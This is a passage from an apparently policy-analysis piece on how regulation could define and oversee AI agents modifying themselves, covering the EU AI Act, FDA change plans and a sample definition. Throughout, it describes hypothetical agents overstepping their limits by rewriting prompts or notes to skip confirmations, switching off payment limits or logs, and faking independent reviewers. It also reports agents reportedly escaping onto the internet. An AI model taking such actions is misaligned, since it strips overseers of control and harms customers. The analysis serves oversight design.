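Weights rank first in the table, as a defender of a weight-only rule would expect. Without the rate of change, weights score 4.5 and memory scores about 0.87, so a single weight change is about five times as hard to govern as a single memory change. Memory's score in the table is close to that of weights because memory changes three and a half times as often.

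The order depends heavily on the chosen values. If the rate for weights were 0.13 instead of 0.20, their load would drop to 0.59, just below memory's. If the company kept every old weight file, so that reversibility were 0.90 instead of 0.10, their load would be 0.10. The numbers fit a rule that treats each weight change as more serious than each saved note, but they don't support ignoring memory, which has about two thirds of the load of weights even on Tallam's values.

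A change made through one route can also spread to another. If the refund agent's notes lead it to issue refunds without asking, its conversations will record those refunds, and a later training run may use the conversations as examples. A weight-only rule would not apply until that training run, after the notes had changed how the agent treated customers.

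## How do existing laws decide which changes count?

Laws on AI products already have to decide which changes matter, because companies keep updating their products after selling them. The laws in this section put duties on the companies that supply or alter AI, and a big enough change can bring new duties. None of them bans self-modification. The EU's AI Act judges whether a change to a high-risk system is big enough by its effect, whichever part of the system changed. For general-purpose models, official guidelines instead use the computing power that went into the change, which leaves out almost anything an agent could do to itself.

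### Effect on compliance or purpose

The Act's high-risk systems include those that rank job applicants or decide who can have credit. Before release, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must show in a conformity assessment that it meets requirements on matters such as risk management, human oversight and accuracy. Article 3(23), which appears on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that meets two conditions:

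- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment.
- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the intended purpose for which the provider had it assessed.

A substantially modified system counts as new and needs a new assessment, but the provider doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects the change didn't affect.

The definition covers any "change to an AI system" and does not mention weights. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page, which explains the rule, gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples, and neither involves training. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), lists fine-tuning among the changes that may count, along with new tools, agent scaffolding, weaker filters and revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities. This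 list is only a proposal for official guidance. The Commission must write guidelines on substantial modification, according to its *Article 96* page, but had not issued them as of June 2026.

The refund agent is probably not high-risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies agents by what they do, and a customer-service agent that processes refunds mainly triggers duties on transparency and personal data. It becomes high-risk if it feeds into decisions on credit or insurance. Until then, no change it makes to itself can be a substantial modification.

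Suppose the delivery company also lets the agent decide which customers may order now and pay next month. Judging whether a person is creditworthy is a high-risk use. In its assessment, the company met the human oversight requirement by having staff confirm every refusal. If the agent stops asking staff, the system may no longer comply, whether the agent rewrote its prompt, saved a note, altered a tool or ordered new weights. A large change to the weights would not count if the system still complied and served the same purpose.

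This test also handles a change of model better than a weight-only rule does. CERRE describes a recruitment system whose vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version, which significantly changes the system's accuracy. Whether that is a substantial modification depends on the effect and on what the vendor planned for, not on whether anyone edited an existing weight file. In another example, a personnel department uses the vendor's settings page to lower the score that applicants need, which may also change the risk even though the code and training data stay the same.

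The purpose part of the test works less well for agents. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as set out in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. An agent can drift into new work while those documents stay the same. CERRE gives the example of a general office assistant that gains tools and planning abilities and starts contributing to high-risk decisions, though nobody deployed it for them. It concludes that the current rules fit such cases badly and that it is unclear whether the agent's provider or the company using it should be responsible.

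An outside company that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties. An agent can't do this, because under the Act a provider must be a person, a company or a public body. So an agent's change still has to be attributed to someone else, even though the definition of substantial modification doesn't specify who has to make it.

### Application dates

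The high-risk requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, sets two start dates. Systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit, must comply from 2 December 2027. AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, must comply from 2 August 2028.

These rules do not apply to systems already on the market by the relevant date unless they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". The main exception is systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the delivery company released its credit agent in 2026 and the agent reorganised its own control code in 2028, the company might have to meet all the high-risk requirements, depending on whether a change the agent made to itself counts as a change in its design.

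### Changes planned in advance

A provider can avoid repeated assessments by planning for changes. Under Article 43(4), when a high-risk system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in the initial assessment and recorded in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications. The recital describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which seems broad enough to include an agent that learns by saving notes.

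The company could state in advance that its credit agent will save facts about how customers pay, but not rules about when to skip a confirmation. It could also set limits, such as a maximum error rate for each age group. CERRE points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to draw up the first assessment, since a broader one leaves room for more changes. But a statement that the agent "may revise its instructions to improve service" would give an inspector almost nothing to check.

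The effects of learning are also hard to predict. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) know of no technique for calculating how far a given amount of fine-tuning might shift a model's behaviour. They doubt that one will appear soon, because the result depends on data that nobody has seen yet. The effects of notes are hard to predict too, since harmless ones have made agents more willing to carry out harmful requests. A provider can more credibly commit in advance to the tests that each change must pass than promise how the agent will behave after hundreds of changes.

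US medical device law combines both approaches. Since December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had explicit legal power to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" as part of its review of a device. For devices that use AI, the FDA recommends that the plan contain:

- a description of the planned changes, including whether the software will make them automatically;
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them;
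- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

The manufacturer then needs no new application for changes that follow the plan. For example, a company whose software finds tumours in scans might plan to retrain it for new types of scanner, provided it still finds a stated share of tumours in a fixed set of test images. The manufacturer can't use the plan to change the device's intended use.

The FDA reviews the plan, whereas Article 3(23) refers to an assessment "carried out by the provider", though the Act requires an outside body to assess some systems. This difference matters for an agent that changes itself, because a company that writes its own plan and judges whether it is good enough has an incentive to leave the agent plenty of room to change.

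Even a good plan can miss effects on other systems. In CERRE's hospital example, one AI system estimates how risky an operation is for each patient, and another uses that estimate to decide how sensitive the patient's alarms should be afterwards. The first system's provider makes an update that its change plan covers, which makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. But the second provider tested its alarm system with the old estimates, so the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed that system. Neither system has clearly undergone a substantial modification, yet patients may face a new risk.

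Several minor updates can together amount to a substantial modification. CERRE suggests that the authorities could check for this periodically, but warns that doing so would add to the burden on companies. It also recommends exempting routine updates from the regime. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave the series support or comments, and they would benefit from lighter duties, though CERRE says the views are the author's own. The periodic check seems especially useful for agents. The refund agent could save 200 notes in a day, and perhaps none of them would count as substantial by itself.

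### Drift that leaves no record

Nannini and colleagues consider agents whose behaviour drifts as they run. The Act's definition of an AI system already includes "adaptiveness after deployment", which they take to cover learning from context and accumulating memory. So a provider can't argue that an agent's notes fall outside the law because they are not part of the model. The hard question for them is where expected adaptation ends and substantial modification begins.

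They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace how its behaviour has drifted. Tracing is necessary because, under the definition of substantial modification, someone has to compare the current system with the one the provider assessed, which requires a record of both. For a model with fixed weights and a fixed prompt, two sets of files are enough. But the credit agent also has notes, skills, settings and code that may change every day. Unless the company decides which of these belong to the assessed system and keeps dated copies, it can't tell whether a change has affected compliance.

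With such copies, the company could give the same 500 old credit applications to Monday's agent and Friday's agent. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose two ways to compare versions of a model, and both would suit this test. One measures each version's abilities across a range of tasks. The other compares the versions' answers question by question, which can reveal differences even when the overall scores are equal. The researchers don't propose a threshold, because they consider how large a change must be to count a legal and policy decision. They also leave open how far components outside the model should be included.

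Nannini and colleagues recommend that a provider start by listing the agent's external actions, the data it uses, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. For the refund agent, a complete inventory would show whether it can reach a fine-tuning service. The provider would need to update the inventory regularly, because an agent that writes its own tools can gain abilities that aren't listed. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on agents or on changes in their behaviour at run time.

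### Counting training operations

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind most agents. Providers must document these models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

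To make this easier to check, the guidelines use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training. The modifier normally becomes a provider if

compute for the modification > ⅓ × compute for the original model

The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same threshold. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each token, the number of weights cancels out, which leaves

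tokens in the modification > ⅓ × tokens in the original training

If a model with 70 billion weights was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the modification would need more than 5 trillion tokens to count. If the refund agent had 2,000 conversations a day, with 2,000 tokens in each, and trained on all of them, collecting that much text would take about 3,400 years.

Here is how four possible changes to the agent compare with the threshold for this model, which is about 2 × 10²⁴ operations:

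| Change | Training operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the system prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Saving a memory note | 0 | 0 |
| Training an adapter on 10 million tokens | At most about 4 × 10¹⁸ | About 1/500,000 |
| Editing a weight matrix directly, without training | 0 | 0 |

The adapter figure is an upper limit because it assumes the compute needed for full fine-tuning, and training only an adapter takes somewhat less. By this measure, the household agent's edit to one of its own matrices was no larger a change than correcting a spelling mistake in a prompt.

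A modifier that doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead, which is one third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The adapter would use about 1/800,000 of the first threshold and 1/8,000 of the second.

The European Commission set the threshold high on purpose. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach it and expects more to do so as companies use more compute for them. The threshold is meant to decide who has to produce documentation, not to detect dangerous agents. It is also only indicative, so a modification that used little compute but greatly changed a model's abilities could still count in principle. But a rule on self-modification that used the same number would exempt every route open to the refund agent.

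Under the guidelines, changes that the original provider makes after the start of a model's main training run don't create a new model, however much compute they use. The provider must keep the documentation up to date and, for a model with systemic risk, continue to assess the risks. An AI company could therefore have an agent retrain the company's own model many times, and it would still legally count as one model.

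It isn't always clear who has modified a model. When a customer fine-tunes through an API, the guidelines suggest that control of the weights may be important. The provider normally keeps the weights, so a fine-tuning run the refund agent ordered might count as the provider's modification. Even if it counted as the delivery company's, it would be far below the threshold.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

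Both of the Act's tests can apply to the same change, because the law treats the model and the agent built on it separately. A small adapter that made the credit agent skip staff confirmation would not come close to turning the delivery company into a model provider, but it could still be a substantial modification of the high-risk system.

### Rules written for a finished product

Both tests require a released version to compare with the changed one. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) argues that such rules may work poorly if models begin to learn from everyday use. An audit before release would show what a model could do at the time, but not what it could do after months of work in a university laboratory. The compute used in original training would also become a worse guide to the model's abilities, which would weaken laws that rely on it, such as the AI Act and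 California's SB 53.

Deciding who is liable would also be harder. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer makes sure that its model does not discriminate by race, and a software company then adapts the model for insurers. A human insurance agent uses it for some time and unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The insurance agent caused the change but may have had no way to notice it, while the developer has the expertise but no longer controls the model. Wilf-Townsend expects pressure for continuous monitoring, checks on individual customers' versions, or limits on how developers let their models change. He warns that monitoring each customer's version could harm privacy.

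Wilf-Townsend calls these predictions speculative and sets autonomous agents aside as a different problem. He also says continual learning might turn out to be little more than better memory, in which case it might not raise major regulatory concerns. But Shao and colleagues found that memory alone can weaken an agent's refusals, so an audit can go out of date without any continual learning in Wilf-Townsend's sense.

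### Frozen weights and a fixed gate

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, October 2026) describes a design for credit checks that freezes the weights to make a changing agent easier to supervise. The agent system can change only its instructions, its tool-calling logic and the way it combines standard procedures. Financial supervisors expect each change to have a cause, a test result, an approver and a way to reverse it. An edit to text or code can have all of these, but nobody can split a round of training into named changes.

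Akhtyamov's agents can't freely rewrite their scaffold, however. Each proposed edit has to pass a fixed gate, which tests it on past cases and records the result before the edit takes effect. The records form a chain, so removing or reordering one would be detectable. Suppose an edit is meant to reduce false alarms. Let n be the number of past cases in which a false alarm was possible, b the number of false alarms that the edit removes, and c the number of new ones it causes. The gate accepts the edit only if both of these hold:

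(b − c)/n − 1.96 × standard error > 0

share of previously correct answers that become wrong ≤ 0.5%

In an invented example, an edit removes 60 false alarms in 1,000 harmless cases and causes 20 new ones. The net improvement is 4 percentage points with a standard error of about 0.9, so the edit meets the first condition. But it also makes the system miss 60 cases that it used to flag, which brings the number of new errors to 80. If the system previously gave 5,000 correct answers, 1.6% of them are now wrong, so the gate rejects the edit.

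Akhtyamov tested the gate in a simulation of a team that checks who owns a company. The rule on which owners to flag changed partway through, and the old scaffold then flagged too many cases. Analysts reviewed every flagged case but only 5% of the cleared ones, so the system received plenty of evidence about false alarms and very little about missed cases. The refund agent would have much the same problem, since customers complain when they don't get a refund but rarely when they get one they shouldn't have.

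In 90 runs, the gate accepted 144 of 7,449 proposed edits, and none of the 144 increased errors on a separate set of cases. When Akhtyamov replaced the gate with a check that edits reduced visible errors, the system accepted 309 harmful edits. In 49 of the 90 runs, it ended up missing more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged. In one group of runs it missed 79.7% on average, while its false-alarm rate was as good as that of a system with the correct rule. The system could not change its weights in either version, so freezing them did not prevent the harmful edits.

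The simulation used no language model. A program picked edits at random from a fixed list that included the correct ones, so the results show how well the gate selects edits, not whether an agent could think of good ones. The gate was sometimes too strict, and after the most drastic rule change it blocked the right edit in half the runs. It also needed a person to write the new rule in a form that could relabel the old cases, because with the old labels it rejected every proposal.

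Neither the AI Act nor the main US guidance on how banks should manage their models requires frozen weights. Akhtyamov notes that regulators revised that guidance in April 2026 and left generative and agentic AI outside its scope. A lender could choose to freeze the weights to keep its changes reviewable, but the model would then miss anything it can't learn from text.

A lender that rents its model over the internet can't fully make that choice. The provider may update the model while the lender's scaffold stays the same, and the change would bypass the gate. Akhtyamov recommends using a fixed version of the model, recording what the tools return, and regularly running a standard set of prompts to check whether the answers have changed.

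## What would a definition covering every route have to say?

A definition of self-modification covering every route would have to say which parts of an agent count, how long a change must last, who must have caused it, how large its effect must be, how small changes add up, and what approval makes a change lawful. If it leaves one of these out, the agent either has a way around the ban or breaks it by doing ordinary work. The EU's rules on substantial modification settle some of these points, but they apply the same way whether an agent or a person caused the change.

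In the United States, most of this would have to be in the statute. In *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026), a handbook for legislators, Aspen Digital explains that Congress used to leave agencies to interpret and update definitions. In its 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, the Supreme Court ended the doctrine that made courts defer to those interpretations. An agency now can't count on a court accepting its reading of a vague definition. Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term, so Aspen Digital goes a little too far in concluding that legislators can no longer hand this job to agencies.

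### Which parts count

A definition that lists weights, prompts, memory, tools and control code covers everything inside the agent but still leaves gaps. Unless it also covers the choice of model, the agent can switch to different weights by editing one line. It must also cover the review process around the agent, or the refund agent can switch off the Friday check of its notes.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, examine when permission a user gave an agent should lapse because the agent has changed. Their broader list of relevant changes includes a new model or provider, new passwords, network access, helper agents, and changes to the approval policy, the sandbox, the logs or the means of undoing a change.

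Adding "anything that shapes the agent's later behaviour" would make the definition too broad. When the refund agent records that it has refunded order 1482, that entry stops it from paying twice, so the definition would cover the order database. Excluding the database would create another loophole, because the agent could write "small refunds need no confirmation" in an order's comment field and read it again later. An agent can use anything it can both write to and read from as memory.

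Zhang and Zhang's test is whether the changed component can influence an action that needs permission, not whether any bytes changed. This test covers the comment and excludes a reworded greeting. But it also covers the entry for order 1482, which influences a payment, so a definition needs more than a description of the parts.

They also point out that an agent's actions can become more consequential without any change to the agent, for example when a coding agent finishes testing a program and starts to release it. A definition that covered such cases would count starting the next step of a job as self-modification. Separate permissions for each step are a better way to handle them.

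### How long a change must last

Ren and colleagues count a change as self-modification only if it outlasts a task, because without a condition on duration, even reading a message would count.

Some very short changes matter, though. An agent could switch off a payment limit, pay $5,000 and switch the limit back on within a second. Removing a limit that people set should therefore count as self-modification, however briefly the limit is off.

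Trials of new rules raise a different problem. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes rules for itself and a separate program decides which to keep. The program replays old cases with the new rule if it can. Otherwise, it lets the rule run in the next three sessions and checks whether the original failure stops or becomes less common.

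In a refund service, those sessions would involve real customers. If the ban covered only permanent changes, an agent could run one trial after another without breaking it. It makes more sense to cover any trial that involves real people or money, but to exempt tests on recorded cases, because they are the safest way to find out what a change does.

Restoring an old version can also be a change. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) treats a restored version as a new one that needs a new decision, even if every byte matches. Suppose the delivery company lowers the refund limit from $20 to $5 on Monday and the agent then restores Sunday's configuration. The company once approved that configuration, but restoring it undoes the company's decision to lower the limit.

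### Who caused it

A definition that covers only the edits an agent makes directly would let it order a fine-tuning run or persuade a manager to click "start". Covering any change the agent "makes or brings about" would include both, but causation alone is too broad a test. If the refund agent annoys a customer, who complains, and a manager then rewrites the agent's prompt, the agent's mistake caused the change, but few people would call it self-modification. A better test is whether the agent chose the content of the change or initiated it. The fine-tuning run would then count because the agent chose the examples, while the prompt rewrite would not, because the manager decided to make it and chose the wording.

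The definition also has to cover agents that act together. If two agents rewrite each other's prompts, neither edits itself, but the pair can change indefinitely without a person deciding anything.

Copies cause a similar problem. In an example from Zhu and Wang, a payment agent is allowed to spend 100 units and run only one copy at a time. It produces two modified successors, and each complies with the rules when checked alone. If both inherit the full spending permission, the pair can spend 200 units. If one successor can read private data and the other can send messages outside the company, they could leak data together, although neither could alone.

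Their solution divides the permission between successors, for instance 60 units for one and 40 for the other. Their software gave the intended answer in all 32 test cases. That shows the bookkeeping works, but not that the people who approve a successor will judge it well. The guarantees also fail if an agent finds a way to pay that the software doesn't check, or creates a copy that the software has no record of.

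A definition that covers copies and successors doesn't need to settle whether a retrained agent is still the same agent.

### How much must change

The strictest test is whether anything has changed at all. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a way to enforce it by tying an agent's credentials to a digital fingerprint of its prompt, model name, tools and memory. Any change cancels the credentials until someone authorises the agent again. Correcting a spelling mistake would require a new authorisation, and an agent that saved 200 notes a day would need 200 of them a day.

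As an alternative, the same paper suggests requiring a new authorisation only after a significant change in capability. This rule would miss the refund agent, which could always call the payment tool and has only stopped asking first.

At least three kinds of effect seem to matter, and a definition that omits any of them has a gap:

- New access or ability. An agent might obtain the password to a fine-tuning service and not use it for months.
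- Different behaviour. An agent might start to favour customers who complain loudly, without gaining any access or breaking any limit.
- Weaker human limits. An agent that switches off its own logs may treat customers exactly as before.

Khanna's controls clause, as reported, covers mainly the third. The second needs a minimum size, or a friendlier greeting would count. It also needs enough test cases to tell a real change from chance. If an agent skips confirmation in a share p of cases, and each version of it runs on n separate test cases, the standard error of the difference between the versions is about

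√(2p(1 − p) / n)

When p is 10%, this is 9.5 percentage points with 20 cases and 1.9 points with 500. A rule that counted any shift of more than five points would work with 500 cases but be meaningless with 20.

### How small changes add up

Tallam calls the main danger "compositional drift", meaning that reasonable updates add up to behaviour nobody authorised. Suppose the rule ignores changes of up to five percentage points, and each of 40 notes makes the refund agent skip confirmation in one more case out of every hundred. If the rule is applied to each note separately, none of them counts, even though the agent's rate of skipped confirmations rises by 40 points. If the rule compares the agent with the last version a person approved, the change exceeds the limit at the sixth note.

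Comparing the agent with its original release would not work for long, because almost any useful agent would eventually differ from that release by more than five points. Each approved version should therefore become the new baseline. But a manager who approved a four-point shift every month would have accepted 48 points in a year, so whoever approves a change should also see the total shift since release.

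Changes can also conflict with each other, so Tayebati and colleagues' program tests all the accepted rules together as well as one by one. It can detect damage only in the cases it has stored. Tallam argues that reviews should be frequent enough to keep up with the deepest part of the agent that is still changing, rather than the part that is easiest to read. A yearly check of the refund agent's instructions would be of little use if its memory changed every day.

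### If taking notes counts, every agent breaks the ban

The main objection to a broad definition is that it counts ordinary learning as self-modification. An agent that saves a customer's new address, or writes down a promise to call back, will act differently next time. If that counts as self-modification, a ban would forbid nearly every useful agent, and the authorities would either ignore it or enforce it selectively. A drafter can't solve this simply by exempting facts and covering rules, because a model may treat a sentence phrased as a fact as an instruction.

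One reply is to exclude everything that the system discards when a task ends. This works for a ten-minute chat, but a research agent may spend a month on one project and write dozens of rules for itself, all of which would technically be excluded as working state. A company could even describe its whole refund service as one task. Counting anything still in use after a set time, such as 24 hours, would fix this, but it would also include a long project's to-do list. The exclusion also doesn't cover the customer's address, which the agent keeps after the task ends.

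It is more promising to exempt certain kinds of change in advance. In Zhang and Zhang's scheme, a user who gives an agent a permission fixes two things. One is an "envelope", the kinds of change that the permission survives. The other is a ceiling B, the full set of actions the agent may ever take under the permission. If the agent proposes to use a set of powers P at some moment, it gets

P ∩ B

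which is the part of P that lies within the ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is refunds of up to $20 and the agent starts with refunds of up to $5. A good record might raise its limit to $20 but never to $30. If the agent changes in a way outside the envelope, such as switching to another provider's model, it loses the permission even for a $2 refund. Zhang and Zhang prove that no change to the agent can take it past the ceiling, as long as a monitor that the agent can't alter checks every such action. They haven't yet measured how often the scheme would interrupt harmless work.

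*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also sets different rules for different kinds of change. It advises developers of commercial agents to rule out weight changes altogether. An agent may write new skills if it uses only tools that people have already approved and each skill passes tests in an isolated environment. In healthcare, finance and law, a person should also review each skill.

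How well such exemptions work depends on how their categories are defined. "Memory notes" is too broad, because it includes the note saying that small refunds need no confirmation. "Facts about one customer, for use only with that customer" is much safer. Chen and colleagues give the example of a user who likes automatic reminders and later asks to pause them during a trip. The new note takes priority for those dates and affects only that user.

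The agent's own model shouldn't decide which category a note belongs to, since it could misfile one. Ordinary code can do part of the sorting by storing each note in a customer's record and loading it only for that customer. Even then, the notes may together make the agent less safe, as happened with Zhao and colleagues' agents, whose notes were all harmless. So the company would still have to test the combined effect of exempt changes.

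The remaining option is to count only changes with a material effect, but people may not know the effect beforehand. In 16 runs of Tayebati and colleagues' system, a program replayed old cases and rejected 383 of the rules the agents had proposed. Of these, 211 (55%) fixed the failure that had prompted them but damaged something that had worked before. Anyone who looked only at the intended improvement would have accepted all 211. The 55% is a share of the rejected rules, not of all self-edits.

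Their replay test is also small, with at most three cases of the original failure and two whose outcomes should stay the same, so chance could decide a close result and harm elsewhere could go unnoticed.

The objection succeeds against a definition that relies on only one of these replies, but it is much weaker against one that combines them, with narrow exemptions for everyday notes, regular tests of the notes' combined effect, and no exemption for changes that weaken a limit.

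### What counts as approval

The IDAIS red line permits self-improvement with a human's explicit approval and assistance. A year later, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that "the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear". Their paper, which came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, doesn't give a full set of criteria, but its advice to developers suggests some. Developers should fully understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, not just know the facts, and should not rely on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust that AI.

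For the refund agent, meaningful approval would probably require at least the following:

- A person approves the change before it affects customers.
- That person understands what will change. A message about a "routine quality update" is not enough.
- Some of the evidence comes from a source that the agent doesn't control.
- The person has the time and the authority to refuse.
- The approval covers one version, not whatever the agent later becomes.

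An agent could easily fake the evidence this condition requires by starting three reviewing agents with different names, all of which recommend the change. Under Zhu and Wang's rules, these reviews would not count as independent, because the agent seeking approval controls all the reviewers. Zhang and Zhang apply similar reasoning to an agent's record. Good results may justify using more of the power that a user has already granted, but they can't justify raising the limit on that power, because the agent may have produced those results itself.

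Strictly requiring approvers to understand each change would in effect ban all new weights, because nobody can yet fully explain how a round of training changed a model's behaviour. The person approving a weight change would have to rely on the training data and on independent tests. It seems reasonable to ask that this person understand what the tests do and don't show.

Rubber-stamping may be the harder problem in practice. Someone who gets 200 requests a day will soon approve them without reading, and if compliance were measured by counting approvals, it would look perfect. Zhang and Zhang warn that users tire in the same way when a system asks them to confirm every action. Exempting everyday notes helps because it leaves fewer requests to read.

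Under the Monitoring Act, evaluators could request estimates of how much AI work went unreviewed. Those estimates would expose a developer who skipped review, but a two-second click might still count as a review. An inspector could learn more by slipping 20 known-bad changes into the queue. If the reviewers approved 18 of them, their other approvals would mean little. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by projecting images of weapons onto the X-ray screen.

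### Four ways to build the ban

A definition that lists the covered parts is the easiest to apply. A company can check before release which files its agent can change, and an inspector can later compare those files with the originals. But engineers keep inventing new components, which an existing list may not cover. An agent can also often store the same skill as a tool, an instruction, a note or code, so it may be able to use a form the list omits. A list also treats all edits to a listed part the same, whether they add an address or a new rule about refunds.

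A test of effects avoids both problems because it covers a change in behaviour whichever part the agent altered. But it takes more work and gives results later, since someone has to run the changed agent to see what it does. An agent might also behave better in tests than in actual use.

Some campaigners would define the ban by outcome, forbidding any AI that could cause human extinction. The legal objection is that a law has to apply before the harm happens. If the catastrophe is the only clear sign that a system was forbidden, nobody will be left to enforce the law. Before then, a company's lawyers can argue that its system isn't covered, and if the penalty is only a fine, the company may treat it as a business expense. The remedy is to forbid the measurable steps that lead to the harm. Nuclear inspectors, for example, treat 8 kg of plutonium as a significant quantity whether or not anyone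 has built a bomb.

This is a good argument against defining a ban by catastrophe, but it doesn't apply to every test of effects. Testing the refund agent on 500 old cases can show, before any serious loss, whether it skips confirmation more often. Companies can get around precise numerical limits by staying just below them. Tax law often deals with this by adding a general rule against avoidance, and the Sanders–Casar penalties for attempts to circumvent the ban would have a similar purpose.

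A limit on what the agent may write to takes effect earliest, because it can prevent the change. Tayebati and colleagues' agent has no tool for editing the evaluator, the program that accepts rules, the stored test cases or the record of past decisions. An instruction alone is a weaker limit, because it works only as long as the model follows it. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) includes a prompt instructing a self-modifying agent not to touch the tests, the evaluation infrastructure or the code that runs the improvement process.

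Even strict write limits leave openings, such as the comment field in the order database or a helpful manager. The limits also depend on software that agents may get past. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, it became known in July 2026 that more than 1,000 agents at OpenAI had found their own way onto the internet, and that the company had taken nearly two weeks to discover it. Tayebati and colleagues say their design doesn't defend against an agent trying to get around it.

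A capability threshold exempts harmless agents and focuses on dangerous ones. In a version from Clymer and colleagues, a system crosses the threshold if AI agents could, within about a year, improve it or another system to the point where it could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The agents would have to do this with help from only a handful of people and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training.

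Clymer and colleagues describe their thresholds as tools for communication, not triggers for action, and it would be hard to prove in court that a system had crossed this one. Tests would also have to cover the model with the best available scaffold, because otherwise a change of scaffold could take it past the threshold unnoticed. The refund agent would always remain far below the threshold.

The designs work better together than alone. A capability threshold could determine which systems face the strictest rules, write limits could protect the controls people set, and a test of effects could cover the remaining changes. The list of parts would then serve as examples.

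### A sample definition

The following wording combines the elements above. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are placeholders.

> 1. An AI system modifies itself when it brings about a change to anything that shapes its later actions. This includes its weights, choice of model, instructions, memory, tools and control code, and the means by which people review, record, limit or stop it.
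> 2. A system brings about a change if it chooses the content of the change or sets it in motion, even if a person, a company or another AI system carries it out. Copies and successors count as the same system, and so do AI systems that change one another.
> 3. Except under 4(a), a change counts only if it outlasts the task that led to it or stays in use for more than 24 hours.
> 4. A change counts only if, together with all other changes since the last approved version, it
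>    (a) weakens or gets around a limit that people set,
>    (b) gives the system access to money, data, tools or computing power that it did not have, or
>    (c) shifts its results on an independent set of tests by more than five percentage points. New weights or a different model count under (c) unless the tests show otherwise.
> 5. The operator may exempt narrow kinds of change from (c) in advance, using a list that the system must not be able to alter. The operator must test the exempt changes together every week, and they count if their combined effect exceeds the margin in (c).
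> 6. A change that counts may take effect only after a person has approved that version. This person must understand what the evidence shows, have evidence that the system did not produce, and be free to refuse.

The presumption about new weights in paragraph 4(c) reflects how hard they are to inspect. The table applies the wording to the refund agent and some other cases:

| Change | Self-modification? | Reason |
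|---|---|---|
| The refund agent rewrites its prompt so that it can pay without asking | Yes | It removes a limit |
| It saves a note that small refunds need no confirmation | Yes | The note weakens a limit for every customer |
| It saves a note that customers respond well to small refunds | Not at first | The note doesn't mention the limit, but counts if tests show a large enough shift |
| It changes the payment tool's code to skip confirmation | Yes | It removes a limit |
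| Staff choose some of its conversations and fine-tune its model on them | No | Staff chose the content and started the run |
| It edits its own weights so that it pays without asking | Yes | It weakens a limit |
| An assistant saves a user's wish to pause reminders during a trip | No, if the operator exempted such notes | It affects only the user who asked |
| An agent orders a fine-tuning run | Yes, unless tests show little effect | The agent chose the examples, and it doesn't matter that the provider did the training |
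| An agent switches to another model | Yes, unless tests show little effect | The agent chose the new model |
| Another model writes an edit to the agent's scaffold | Yes, if the agent asked for it or the two edit each other | If a developer set up the other model to improve the agent, the answer is unclear |

The note that customers respond well to small refunds could lead the agent to skip confirmation, and the company might not find out until the weekly test. Daily tests would shorten the delay but cost more. The tests also have to include small refunds to catch the problem, and the company may not think of this before the problem appears.

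The last row is harder to fix. A developer could start an automatic optimiser once and let it rewrite the agent's scaffold for a year. Because the developer started the optimiser, its edits might count as ordinary maintenance even if no person ever read them. Paragraph 2 could cover every change an AI writes, but it would then apply to routine software updates that programmers produce with AI tools. A narrower fix would treat an edit as the developer's own only if a person chose or reviewed its content.
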